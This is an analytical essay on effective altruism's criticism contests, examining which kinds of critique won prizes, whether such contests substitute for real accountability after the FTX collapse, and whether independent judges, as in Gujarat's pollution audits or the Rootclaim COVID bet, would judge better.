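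Alexander, like ConcernedEAs, would expect trouble for a critic who names prominent people. They disagree about abstract attacks on the movement's foundations, which Alexander expects people to applaud and ConcernedEAs expect people to resist. Some of the 2022 entries show how each kind of criticism did.

| | Threatens nobody in particular | Threatens a named organisation or person |
|---|---|---|
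| Works within the framework | Crisford on anthropic shadow: $5,000 | Anonymous on CEA: $5,000; Sempere on criminal justice grants: $5,000 |
| Questions the framework, or who holds power in it | Nielsen: $5,000; Alterman: $5,000 | Plant on how Open Philanthropy chooses causes: $1,000; the entry on demographics and power: nothing; Rone: nothing |

Nielsen and Tyler Alterman did well despite questioning basic assumptions, which counts against ConcernedEAs' view. The specific attacks on CEA and Open Philanthropy did equally well, so Alexander's distinction doesn't predict who wins prizes, though he was writing about how people react to criticism, not about contests. The critiques that did worst questioned the framework or its distribution of power and also named someone with something to lose. However, these are selected examples, and readers remember Rone's entry only because FTX collapsed.

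The specific attacks were also less threatening to their targets than the table suggests, because it is easier to accept criticism of something that is over. Open Philanthropy had ended its criminal justice programme before Sempere criticised it, as Alexander noted. Many of the complaints about CEA dated from an earlier period of turbulence, and the judges wondered how much anyone could still do about them.

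Prominent people's ideas were an acceptable target. Magnus Vinding won $1,000 for criticising one of Will MacAskill's arguments, and Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for criticising Ajeya Cotra's forecast. But no public winning entry was mainly about a leader's conduct, a subject the rules had warned entrants to avoid. That warning may have kept out some of the least agreeable critiques before judging began.

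In *Effective criticism*, Klee proposes a different test, whether a critique requires anyone to act. Klee describes a friend who readily agrees that he is overweight but argues when somebody suggests skipping the sugary cocktails. The general claim sounds like a call to action, but the friend can accept it and still order the drink. Klee recommends starting from the agreed general point and then spelling out what should follow. For Nielsen's essay, this might mean asking the judges who liked the phrase "EA judo" what result would lead them to give up the principle he was attacking. By this test, a critique's agreeableness depends on what its target would have to do next. Sempere, whose entry was private, was the only winner the 2022 judges asked for a report on that.

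Alexander also argued that fundamental change begins with specific complaints. Astronomers noticed that Newton's theory mispredicted Mercury's orbit by about forty arc-seconds per century, a tiny discrepancy that Einstein's theory later explained. Alexander thought a hundred complaints like Sempere's might reveal some broader failure in EA. Several of his readers replied in Astral Codex Ten that Einstein had worked mainly from thought experiments and used Mercury to persuade other physicists. One result of the contests modestly supports Alexander. Bates, Sam Nolan and Noah Haber each examined GiveWell's calculations and objected that it relied on single best guesses, and GiveWell agreed to publish ranges for its key figures. This changed its method slightly, but not its goals or its right to decide.

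### Weaker, older or already answered?

Fundamental critiques may also lose because they are worse. One reader objected that ConcernedEAs seemed to assume that effective altruists reject anti-capitalist and postcolonial arguments out of closed-mindedness, when the arguments might just be bad. The philosopher Alice Crary's "Against Effective Altruism" calls the movement's embrace of earning to give "a textbook case of moral corruption". Another reader thought it mostly took the anti-capitalist case for granted, and noted that on Crary's own account EA would cease to exist if it accepted her criticism. A movement could reject such criticism even after considering it carefully.

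When somebody asked for one good deep critique that hadn't received proper consideration, the answer was Rone's essay, which ConcernedEAs had already used as their example. One losing essay, chosen after the scandal, is weak evidence for a general claim about how the movement treats its critics.

Another explanation that doesn't involve bias is age, since many of the academics' entries were out of date and the standard broad objections were familiar. But people can discuss an objection for years without answering it. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, the judge called the old complaint about uncertainty over causes probably the fairest one from outsiders. The judge also announced an "EA Bug Tracker", partly to find out why old criticisms kept returning.

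Counting the fundamental critiques among the losing entries would be a first step towards testing whether the judging favoured agreeable ones. After disqualifications, about 296 entries competed in 2022, and roughly one in ten won. Between three and five of the winners were fundamental critiques. That would be a proportionate share if about 30 to 50 of all the entries were fundamental critiques. If 100 were, they won less than half as often as the average entry. Most of the entries are on the EA Forum, so someone could do much of this count now.

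A low success rate still wouldn't show whether the judges were biased or the critiques were poor. If fundamental critiques lost because they were old, old narrow critiques should have lost about as often. Judges who rejected an entry as already answered could name the answer, and a neutral person could check whether it dealt with the objection.

Quality is harder to test, because judges may see a flaw in an argument only when they dislike its conclusion. One could give them pairs of essays with the same structure and equally good evidence, one attacking the assumptions behind EA and the other attacking those behind, say, a church's charity work. If the judges found only the first essay vague, a difference in quality couldn't explain it. But the honest judge in the earlier illustration might also fail this test, since someone who is 90 percent sure of EA's assumptions and undecided about the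 church's would be swayed more by the second essay.

To show whether low scores reflect honest conviction or a wish to protect the sponsor, a contest would need its judges to record how confident they were in their views before and after reading each essay, and how far they trusted its method. If those records explained the scores, the judges' existing beliefs would have determined which essays won. If judges with a stake in what an essay criticised scored it lower than equally confident judges without one, self-interest would be the better explanation. Open Philanthropy came closest to collecting this data. It published the range of its judges' estimates before its AI contest, but not their estimates afterwards.

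## Do the contests lend legitimacy or replace accountability?

Even a fairly judged contest might do harm by making its sponsor look more accountable than it is. Carla Zoe Cremer, who co-wrote the 2021 critique of existential risk studies, made this accusation most directly. After the critique, she tried to persuade the leaders of effective altruism to change how they made decisions. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), published two months after FTX collapsed, she wrote that effective altruists had congratulated themselves for running an essay competition, and had left 253 comments on her paper, but had changed nothing that could have made a difference.

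Her accusation depends on four claims: that running a contest makes a sponsor look open to criticism, that people trust the sponsor more as a result, that this trust extends to matters the contest didn't test, and that people who trust the sponsor more press it less for stronger checks, such as audits or outside investigations. There is decent evidence that contests make sponsors look open, but hardly any that they reduce the pressure for stronger checks.

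### What a contest does for a sponsor's reputation

When Arjmand announced GiveWell's winners, NickLaing, the health worker in Uganda, called it amazing that GiveWell had given $20,000 to one of its biggest critics. He thought this should be good publicity for effective altruism but doubted the news would get out. In *Structural flaws in the EA movement*, a discussion from July 2025, a commenter defending the movement pointed out that CEA had even paid people to write red-teaming posts. People were still citing the 2022 contest nearly three years later as evidence that the movement takes criticism seriously.

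However, these commenters already knew the movement well, as did Open Philanthropy when it praised the Future Fund's AI prize. None of them was an outside donor deciding whether to give, or a journalist deciding whether to investigate. Some people who looked more closely were less impressed. *How democratic is effective altruism really* says that the 2022 prizes look at first like strong evidence that the movement rewards criticism, but that the list of winners complicates this.

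Nobody seems to have measured whether contests make people trust their sponsors more. In theory, a contest should raise trust only if open-minded funders are more likely to run one than funders who just want to look open-minded. Suppose a donor thinks there is an even chance that a funder is open-minded, and believes that 60 percent of open-minded funders would run a contest but only 20 percent of the others would. Hearing about a contest should then raise the donor's confidence that the funder is open-minded from 50 to 75 percent. If the donor believes 60 percent of both kinds would run one, the contest shouldn't change that confidence.

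That second case is plausible because contests are cheap. The 2022 prizes came to less than a tenth of a percent of what the Future Fund gave away in total. The work a sponsor does afterwards is a better sign of sincerity. GiveWell, for example, sorted 100 suggestions, which a funder interested only in its image could have skipped.

It is easier to show that people could trust a contest too much. A donor might reasonably have felt safer about GiveWell's chlorine dispensers after two winners had gone through the estimate, but nobody could have found its biggest error by checking a spreadsheet.

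The 2022 contest covered far more ground, but its organisers had cautioned entrants against criticising individuals. Outsiders could learn from the results how a panel responded to arguments about ideas and organisations, but almost nothing about whether the movement's leaders would act on a report that a donor was dishonest. There doesn't seem to be a known case, though, of a donor or journalist who trusted Bankman-Fried's philanthropy because it had paid for criticism.

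### Why admitting faults might protect an institution

Several older works, none of them about prizes, explain how inviting criticism might reduce the pressure on an institution. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency that built dams and promoted better farming in a poor part of the South. He used "co-optation" to mean bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to head off threats to it. In formal co-optation, the outsiders get a public role and some of the work but no real power, while in informal co-optation they get real power without much public acknowledgement.

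The Authority gave the region's agricultural colleges control of its farm programme, and in return it gained powerful local allies. The allies then changed its policies. For example, the Authority bought less of the land around its reservoirs than some of its planners had wanted. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits Selznick's book with inspiring later scholars to study organisations as places where interest groups struggle with each other.

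A contest winner is a little like a member of a powerless committee, with public recognition but no vote on any grant. But winners don't join the organisation, so they have no duty to defend it and can keep attacking it. Selznick's term fits better when a sponsor hires or funds its critics. GiveWell told entrants that it might invite the best of them to apply for jobs. Open Philanthropy paid the winners of its essay contest and also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, an existing grantee that hadn't entered. Even then, Selznick's study suggests that the critics and the funder might change each other.

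"Operation Margarine", a short essay in the French critic Roland Barthes's *Mythologies* (1957), describes an advertisement in which people are appalled at the idea of cooking with margarine, then find that it tastes good and costs less. Barthes thought that novels and films defended the army and the Church in the same way, by showing the institution's cruelty or narrow-mindedness and then winning the audience back. He compared this to vaccination and wrote, "A little 'confessed' evil saves one from acknowledging a lot of hidden evil."

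An advertiser writes both the complaint and the reassurance that follows, but the contests' sponsors didn't write the entries, and some winning entries offered no reassurance. Nielsen rejected the movement's central principle and offered nothing to replace it, and all six winners of Open Philanthropy's contest questioned the case for one of its main causes. Barthes's account would fit much better if the sponsors had given prizes only to entries that pointed out small faults.

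Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US urban programmes, ranked eight ways of involving residents in official decisions in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed consultation and placation in the middle and regarded both as tokenism. Consultation ranks no higher because officials who hold meetings or send out surveys don't promise to use the opinions they collect. Placation, just above it, lets residents advise officials, who then decide whether the advice is any good.

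Funder-run contests fall roughly on these two rungs. The Future Fund's jury would have been slightly higher, since outsiders could have recommended prizes that the Fund had refused. But Arnstein was writing about residents whose own neighbourhoods were at stake. Few entrants to GiveWell's contest were likely to use the bed nets it funds, so giving entrants more power wouldn't have given more to the people the charities serve.

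The political theorist Rob Reich argued in *Just Giving* (2018) that foundations with their own money lack the accountability that customers impose on companies and voters impose on politicians. Their grantees also have a strong incentive to flatter them. Reich still defended foundations, arguing that their independence lets them try long, risky experiments that governments and companies avoid. If he is right, a contest that helps a funder learn without restricting its choices might be a reasonable compromise.

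His description fits Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund better than GiveWell. GiveWell depends on many donors who can give elsewhere, so it has a lot to gain from public trust. The other two got most or all of their money from a few very rich people and needed that trust much less. The legitimacy argument is therefore most plausible for GiveWell, which also did the most to show what it had changed.

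### Accountable to whom?

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, divided accountability into explanation, questioning, judgement and consequences. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, so the people judging an organisation don't need the power to fine or dismiss anyone.

| Contest | Obligation to explain | Questioning | Judgement | Consequences |
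|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest | None for the organisations criticised; the judges commented on each winner | On almost any subject, and anonymously if the critic wished | A panel drawn largely from EA organisations, with readers commenting afterwards | Prizes for critics, possible embarrassment for targets, and one request for a follow-up report |
| Change Our Mind Contest | None, but GiveWell answered several winners in detail | On errors in its existing estimates | Two GiveWell researchers | Changes to estimates and grants, where GiveWell agreed |
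| AI Worldview Prize | None; the Fund said it wouldn't explain refusals | On three probabilities | The Fund, then a jury of superforecasters | Extra prizes on the jury's recommendation, subject to the Fund's final say; FTX collapsed before any of this could happen |
| AI Worldviews Contest | None; Open Philanthropy published its judges' range of views before the contest but said little afterwards | On two probabilities | Anonymous Open Philanthropy staff | Prizes for critics, possible embarrassment for the funder |

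The contests did best at letting entrants question the sponsor, but none obliged the sponsor to answer. GiveWell came closest by replying in detail, though it chose which points to answer and when. For example, Arjmand admitted that GiveWell had known for a while about a badly structured and confusing calculation in its bed net analysis, and had prepared a corrected version months earlier without publishing it. Several entrants noticed a problem with the calculation, which could help make fixing it a higher priority, but they couldn't set GiveWell a deadline.

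The two AI contests are also further from accountability because entrants argued about when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, not about what the funders had done with their money. Even a binding verdict from an outside jury would have held a funder to account only for its probability estimates.

### Cremer's proposals

Cremer had suggested something much closer to what Bovens describes. After funders commented on the EA Forum that they wanted to pay for work critical of EA, she drafted *EA Structural Reforms* and circulated it among them. In February 2022, a month before Vaintrob and her colleagues published their plan for a contest, Cremer took a list of proposals to Will MacAskill and argued for them in his office for an hour.

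The draft separates measures she thought organisations should hire someone to implement from measures that needed more research. She was fairly sure about legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers, public lists of every institution's funders, and detailed reporting of conflicts of interest in grantmaking. She also wanted each institution to halve its reliance on EA money within five years, so that it would have to convince outsiders that its work was good.

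Her most ambitious proposal was for collective funding decisions, also within five years. Organisations would start with small pots of money in a cause where mistakes were unlikely to do much harm. People would argue in public before voting, experts would have appropriate weight, and the organisers would compare different voting methods. Meanwhile, randomly chosen members of the movement would review the decisions of an existing grant committee.

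The proposal most like a criticism contest was a yearly "online forum of concerns". Everyone in EA could raise worries about the central organisations and vote on which were most pressing, and one of those organisations would promise beforehand to address a certain number of the top ones. The community would choose the winning criticisms, and the organisation would have to respond to them, which none of the four contests required, though there would still be no penalty for a poor response. One of her more tentative ideas was a "counter foundation", with its own staff and donations, to investigate EA and other philanthropic institutions.

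The most serious objections are to collective grantmaking. *The EA community does not own its donors' money* argues that Open Philanthropy's leaders and staff make far better funding decisions than almost anyone else in EA would, let alone a group chosen by lottery. On this view, conflicts of interest and insularity are small problems compared with a lack of deep understanding. A reader of *How democratic is effective altruism really* argued that most people don't care whether charity is effective, so the most democratic form of effective altruism would be to stop doing it.

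Neither objection has much force against the rest of the list. An organisation can protect whistleblowers and publish its conflicts of interest while letting its experts decide every grant, and the reader who mocked the call for democracy liked the idea of whistleblower protection. Expertise in malaria or AI doesn't help grantmakers see their own conflicts. Cremer herself didn't think disclosure would be enough. She pointed out in *How effective altruists ignored risk* that the energy company Enron had been thorough in both reporting its conflicts of interest and evading the rules.

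Cremer reported that none of her suggestions had been adopted. MacAskill had told her that the movement's leaders held quite a range of opinions. *Moving Toward More Concrete Proposals for Reform* offers a less suspicious explanation for the lack of progress, which is that proposals for changing the movement's governance were often too vague to be of much use. It recommends raising a modest amount of money to develop better ones. The criticism partly applies to the version of her proposals that Cremer circulated among funders, which left out her reasons. She said she would write them up only if she got a clear signal that it was worth her time.

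### The investigation that critics wanted after FTX

The collapse of FTX led to calls for a stronger check than any contest. In *CEA EV OP RP should engage an independent investigator*, a forum user asked the movement's main organisations to hire someone with no connection to EA, probably a lawyer, to find out whether their key people had known about the fraud. Someone evidently from inside one of the organisations replied that they were already exploring this.

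One of them, Effective Ventures, did hire a law firm, Mintz, to investigate. Effective Ventures consisted of two charities, one British and one American, that legally housed CEA, 80,000 Hours and other projects. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (December 2023) reports that the lawyers found no evidence that anyone at the organisation had known about the fraud. The charities kept the other findings private, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. They repaid the $26.8 million they had received from FTX in 2022, tightened their checks on donors, and announced that their projects would become independent organisations.

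The British charity also had to answer to a regulator, the Charity Commission for England and Wales, which opened an inquiry in December 2022 and used its legal powers several times to obtain documents from the trustees and others. In its *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the Commission concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently after FTX collapsed. It was less satisfied with how the charity had operated before then. Two trustees had roles in FTX's philanthropy, nobody had received formal training on conflicts of interest, and new trustees hadn't had to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022. However, the Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over FTX's money.

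This was accountability in Bovens's full sense, since the regulator could compel answers and impose penalties, though in the end it only gave advice. But its job was to check whether the trustees of one charity had done their legal duty, and it didn't examine why people throughout the movement had promoted Bankman-Fried after hearing warnings about him.

In 2023 Julia Wise of CEA, Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy spent about two person-months on possible reforms. They produced advice on boards, whistleblowing and conflicts of interest, but found few reforms that were clearly worthwhile, because some thoughtful people often expected a proposal to do more harm than good. Julia (2023), in *Project on organizational reforms in EA*, listed a comprehensive investigation of the movement's links with FTX among the projects the group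 would like to see, and said that as far as the group knew, nobody was doing one.

In April 2024, Rebecca Kagan wrote in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* that she had resigned from the American charity's board partly over how leaders had acted before and after the crisis. She wanted an external investigation with public results. In the comments, Rob Bensinger complained that people in EA would happily spend hundreds of hours on "fun 'criticism of EA' contests" but wouldn't pay a single investigator to review the biggest disaster in the movement's history. His own post, *Why hasn’t EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?*, reports that CEA staff and others had confirmed that no such investigation had taken place or was planned.

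Someone involved in the early response to the collapse gave Bensinger a list of practical reasons against an investigation. People were exhausted, lawyers were telling them not to talk about FTX, old confidentiality agreements covered some of the relevant meetings, and a court might demand the investigators' notes. Many leaders also thought they already knew what had happened and found it rather boring. Habryka thought reputation played a larger part, because leaders feared the damage a bad investigation could do and so demanded such a high standard that nobody would attempt one. A commenter on Bensinger's post guessed that an investigation would take perhaps 100 interviews and a year of one person's work, which might well cost no more than the 2022 contest's prizes.

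Another commenter, Ben West, doubted that an investigation would teach people much about preventing fraud. He argued that a bank that relied on its executives hearing rumours would need proper controls, not executives who interpreted rumours better. He suggested that companies founded to earn money for charity could adopt some of the controls that US law requires of public companies. David Mathers objected that "rumour" was a misleading word for former colleagues' first-hand reports of serious dishonesty. Habryka thought a case study of what had gone wrong with FTX would be one of the best ways to work out what should replace informal warnings, though he didn't claim that an investigation was the best thing anyone could do.

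*We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, from July 2024, lists the questions that were still unanswered. One is about a New Yorker report that someone warned a private chat group of EA leaders in July 2022 that the authorities were investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. The criticism contest was accepting entries at the time. Two years later, according to the post, no leader had publicly acknowledged the warning except to deny having seen it.

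That October, the chief executive of Effective Ventures published *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, which covers what the charities had done but isn't meant as a full account of the lessons of FTX. No independent public investigation of the movement's leaders appears to have followed by late 2026.

### Substitution or coexistence?

The movement had a criticism contest but not the investigation its critics wanted. The contest replaced the investigation only if the investigation would have been more likely without the contest, and these two facts don't show that it would have been.

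Most of the evidence is against the legitimacy argument. Cremer had put her proposals to MacAskill before the organisers announced their plan, so the contest can't have caused the leaders' initial reluctance. She had already noticed people praising and agreeing with criticism but then doing little about it. None of the reasons people gave Bensinger for the lack of an investigation involved the contest. Both Cremer and Bensinger used the contest to embarrass the movement into doing more, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

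Gooen offered another explanation on Twitter, which he called a quick guess that was probably wrong. He thought the few people at the top of EA didn't care much whether the community trusted them, because they funded it and it had little power over them. If that is true, they didn't need a contest to avoid an investigation. In a comment on the reform project, he also said that Open Philanthropy would probably be one of the main funders of any such investigation, which might discourage the investigators from exposing its mistakes.

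The law firm's narrow investigation is more likely than the contest to have served as a substitute for accountability. In the Washington Post, the head of CEA cited it as evidence that EA organisations had taken the collapse as an opportunity for reflection and reform. A commenter on *Recent and upcoming media related to EA* objected that the investigation's main purpose had been public relations. Unlike an essay contest, a legal inquiry can clear an organisation of knowing about a crime. Once that most alarming question is answered, many people may lose interest in the others.

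GiveWell's behaviour also counts against the view that contests replace accountability. After its contest, its staff red-teamed its top charities and paid outsiders to survey the people using the chlorine dispensers. GiveWell might have done more without the contest, but there is no sign that it treated the contest as enough scrutiny.

Defenders of the contests can go further and argue that the complaint misjudges their purpose. The sponsors presented them as ways to learn, and Arjmand judged GiveWell's contest worthwhile because it had improved the analyses and shown that many people wanted to help with them. A company can put out a suggestion box without being accused of avoiding its auditors. Without the contests there would usually have been nothing in their place, and a foundation that never invites criticism is no more accountable than one that does. If critics attack only the funders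 that invite criticism, other funders will learn not to invite it.

The contests also gave critics money, readers and a public record. The record let people count how many critiques of each kind had won, and find Rone's essay after FTX failed. A funder that handled criticism in private would have given its critics far fewer of these resources.

These are good reasons to run contests, and they make it harder to believe that the organisers were cynical. There is no proof that any of them wanted to win credibility with little effort, and Vaintrob and her colleagues denied it. Contests are harmless if funders also face stronger checks, but even well-meant contests could reduce the demand for those checks. A funder that does better than the average foundation may still have far too little oversight.

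Showing that a contest had replaced another form of accountability would require evidence such as board minutes recording that a funder dropped a planned audit because the contest had gone well. Emails in which a funder answered a request for an investigation by pointing to its prizes would be nearly as strong evidence.

An experiment could test whether criticism contests make donors less likely to want an outside audit of a funder. Researchers could give one group of donors a description of a funder, give a second group the same description plus a paragraph about its criticism contest, and also tell a third group that the funder's own staff had judged the entries. If 60 percent of the first group wanted an audit but only 45 percent of the second did, the contest would have reduced demand by a quarter. If 60 percent of the third group also wanted one, funders could avoid most of the problem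 by being clear about who the judges were.

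## Would independent judges do better?

Two days after Open Philanthropy opened its AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023, David Thorstad asked whether it would consider a broader panel of judges. Thorstad, a philosopher who had won a prize in the 2022 contest, thought the funder's views on AI were strong and niche. He expected the contest to be more credible if the judges' opinions were closer to those of the whole field. Most of the arguments for and against outside judges came up in the discussion that followed below Schukraft and Favaloro's announcement.

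### Persuasive to the funder, or sound?

Schukraft replied that Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges but decided against them because the staff wanted essays that would change their own thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to represent their point of view. A commenter called Larks agreed, arguing that the contest was meant to inform Open Philanthropy's work, not to win credibility with a third party, and that nobody else could say what had informed that work. If the panel included a social conservative, for example, an essay might win with arguments that appealed to her but did not persuade Open Philanthropy. Larks thought a funder that wants more perspectives should hire people who hold them and invite entries from more kinds of people.

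Thorstad conceded that a funder looking for arguments it finds compelling should pick all the judges from its own staff. But he wanted arguments that really are compelling, whatever the funder thinks of them. He said many social scientists expect like-minded groups to drift into groupthink and extreme views, especially when the members selected themselves and talk mostly online. So he expected the contest mainly to confirm what Open Philanthropy already believed.

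The two sides wanted different things, and how much this matters depends on how well the staff recognise sound arguments. If they do so very well, both aims lead to the same winners and outside judges only add expense. If groupthink has damaged their judgement, they will pass over some of the best essays without noticing. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink. He also said after the contest that other employees might have chosen different winners. This weakens his earlier argument, because it suggests that the funder had no single point of view for the judges to represent.

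When David Mathers, another commenter, pressed for details, Thorstad described how he thought foundations normally run scientific prizes. In his account, the foundation puts at most one or two of its own people on the panel and fills the rest with respected scientists, academics and industry professionals. Entrants get at least six months, so they can do original research, and they write at the usual length for a research paper. Reviewers don't know who wrote each paper. Open Philanthropy allowed less than three months from the announcement, although it accepted work published since the previous September. It warned that it would find essays over 5,000 words harder to engage with, and promised blind grading only in the first round. A funder could keep its own staff as judges and still adopt most of Thorstad's other suggestions.

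Mathers thought that Schukraft's answer might miss the point. If a more diverse group is more likely to be right, perhaps a funder shouldn't act on its own opinion, and could instead commit in advance to acting on the group's judgement. Another commenter objected that hardly any organisation would defer unconditionally to a board of outsiders that rejected one of its main causes. If the funder weighed the board's arguments for itself, it would be doing roughly what the contest already let it do.

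A funder could also promise to act on some of an outside panel's choices, and an invented example shows why such a commitment matters. Suppose the entries include ten sound critiques. A staff panel recognises two, and the funder acts on both. An outside panel recognises six, but the funder acts on only one because its staff reject the other five. Using outside judges has tripled the number of sound critiques that win prizes but halved the number the funder acts on. If the funder had promised to act on half of the outside panel's choices, it would have acted on three sound critiques, but it would also have had to act on some of the panel's mistakes.

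A funder that picks its own outside judges can still do a lot to determine the verdict, even if it employs none of them. Thorstad had called Open Philanthropy's views niche, but Mathers pointed to a recent poll in which 55 percent of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the human race. Mathers himself put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI by 2100 at perhaps 1 in 1,000. Superforecasters would have made a much more sceptical panel than worried members of the public. A panel of eminent academics in 2023 might well have rewarded forecasts of AGI that now look too slow.

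### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that independence changes people's judgements comes from environmental auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required highly polluting factories to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could lose its certification for false reports, and it couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

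Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another system together with the state regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and they randomly chose about half of these for the new arrangement, which lasted two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
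- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges measured a random fifth of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

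Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, to about 6 percent. According to a summary of the research by Duflo and colleagues, auditors under the old system reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59 percent. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most.

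Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more honestly when the plant hadn't chosen or paid them. So the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This is encouraging for anyone who wants independent judges, but it also shows that a funder would achieve little by recruiting and paying a few outside experts, as plants did with auditors under the old Gujarat system. An expert who hopes to be invited back, or to get a grant one day, has much the same incentive as an auditor who wants next year's contract.

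Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They thought the parts depended on one another. For example, repeat measurements would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

A contest could copy some of this. Organisers could draw judges by lot from a large pool and pay them from money that the sponsor can't withdraw. They could also have a second group score a fifth of the entries again. But honest judges may disagree about an essay on population ethics in a way that honest people measuring the same chimney should not, so a gap between two scores wouldn't show who was wrong. Paying judges according to how closely they agreed would encourage them to guess what the others thought.

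Some of a funder's beliefs can be checked by measurement, as emissions can. Anyone with enough money can count the households that use a chlorine dispenser. GiveWell encouraged Helen Keller Intl, a charity it funds to distribute vitamin A, to improve its monitoring, and the charity now requires independent checks of 10 percent of households. The lesson from Gujarat applies almost directly to claims like these. But a claim about the risk from AI may not be checked until decades too late, and nobody can measure whether utilitarianism is true. Independent judges of such claims would have one less motive to get them wrong, but they could still share the funder's mistakes or make new ones.

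### An outside judge for one prize

The American author Sam Harris ran a criticism contest in which someone else judged the quality of the arguments and Harris judged whether they had persuaded him. His book *The Moral Landscape* argues that science can determine human values. In August 2013 he invited anyone to refute it in under 1,000 words. He offered $2,000 for the best essay and $20,000 for any essay that changed his mind, in which case he would also recant in public (Harris, 2014, *The Moral Landscape Challenge*).

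The philosopher Russell Blackford chose the best of more than 400 essays in Sam Harris's contest. A commenter in *P/S/A—Sam Harris offering money for a little good philosophy* noticed that the larger prize still depended on Harris alone, who would decide whether he had been persuaded.

Blackford picked an essay by Ryan Born, who had taught philosophy at Georgia State University. Born argued that Harris had assumed the values he said science could provide. Harris had already answered this objection in the book by pointing out that every science takes some values for granted. Scientists have to value logic and evidence, and medicine assumes that health is good. Born replied that valuing evidence doesn't tell physicists which theory is right, whereas assuming that well-being is the highest good settles the main question of ethics in advance. And while nobody can imagine medicine without the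 aim of health, some serious moral theories don't put well-being first.

In his response, *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, Harris (2014) congratulated Born but didn't meet the condition for the $20,000, which was that he recant. He explained that he used "science" broadly enough to include a plumber testing a pipe. If readers agreed that moral truths exist but preferred not to call the search for them science, he thought they disagreed with him only about words.

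Because Blackford judged independently, Harris had to answer in public an objection he believed he had already dealt with. Born's objection was one of the most common among the entries, and a judge who cared about novelty would probably have marked it down, as judges may have done with familiar objections in the 2022 EA contest. Blackford chose the most persuasive version of it he could find.

The three men had planned a longer exchange, with Blackford as moderator and commentator. They gave up because they couldn't keep what Harris called "our hairsplitting and backtracking" from boring and confusing readers. The published exchange therefore ended with Harris's reply and included no ruling from Blackford on whether that reply had met the objection.

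### A sponsor who lost

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, gave up much more control. His project Rootclaim calculates probabilities for disputed claims, and he offers to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. One of these was that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student convinced that it came from animals, took the bet.

Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes how Wilf and Miller advertised for judges online and agreed on two, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in immunology and an applied mathematician with experience in virology. The contestants paid each judge $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The judges heard three long debates, questioned both sides and ruled for Miller, so Wilf lost his $100,000.

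Wilf lost a lot of money on the verdict but didn't change his mind. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had published a new analysis that made a laboratory leak look even more likely. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) complained that the judges had mishandled the numbers, ending up with a kind of average of the two sides that rewarded the more extreme one. His side had put the odds against one feature of the virus evolving naturally at only 20 to 1 to allow for mistakes in its own reasoning, although he believed he could have argued for a million to 1. Miller made no such allowance when he put the odds against a leaked virus first appearing at the Wuhan market at 10,000 to 1. Taken literally, the two figures together favour Miller by 500 to 1. The judges said that their calculations had only supplemented their ordinary reasoning.

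Wilf may have been a bad loser, but outside judges can make mistakes, and a brilliant debater can beat someone with a better case. Even Wilf conceded that Miller knew far more about the subject. Whoever was right about the virus, a funder that lost a similar debate about AI could pay up and go on making the same grants, unless it had made a promise like the one Mathers suggested.

Letting both sides choose the judges also takes time. According to Astral Codex Ten, Steve Kirsch, a wealthy opponent of vaccines, and Wilf had spent a year trying to agree on judges for another bet. Scott Alexander and Wilf couldn't agree on terms for a bet about vitamin D. A funder could use such negotiations to delay a critic indefinitely. Miller also had to risk a large part of his savings, whereas entrants to a contest risk only their time.

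Miller took that risk because he thought a fair judge had an 80 percent chance of agreeing with him, which put the chance that both judges would rule against him at 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent. This is correct only if the judges make their mistakes independently. If the same things would mislead both, the chance is 20 percent, and the second judge adds no protection. Most of the 2022 contest's thirteen judges came from the same movement, so they were probably a weaker safeguard than thirteen independent judges would have been. Thirteen economists from one university would have a similar problem.

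### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it could repair | What it would cost or leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts chosen by the funder | Groupthink among the funder's staff | The experts may want grants, and the funder may ignore the winners |
| Judges agreed with the critics | The funder's control over who decides | Slow negotiations, and someone has to speak for the critics |
| A second panel of opponents | Neglect of critiques based on other values | Opponents may reward essays that flatter their own beliefs |
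| Separate prizes for soundness and persuasion | Confusion about what a prize means | Two panels, and less money for each prize |
| Published reasons | Uncertainty about why entries won or lost | Judges' time, and a temptation to write bland comments |
| A duty to reply | Strong critiques that nobody answers | Staff time, and replies can be evasive |
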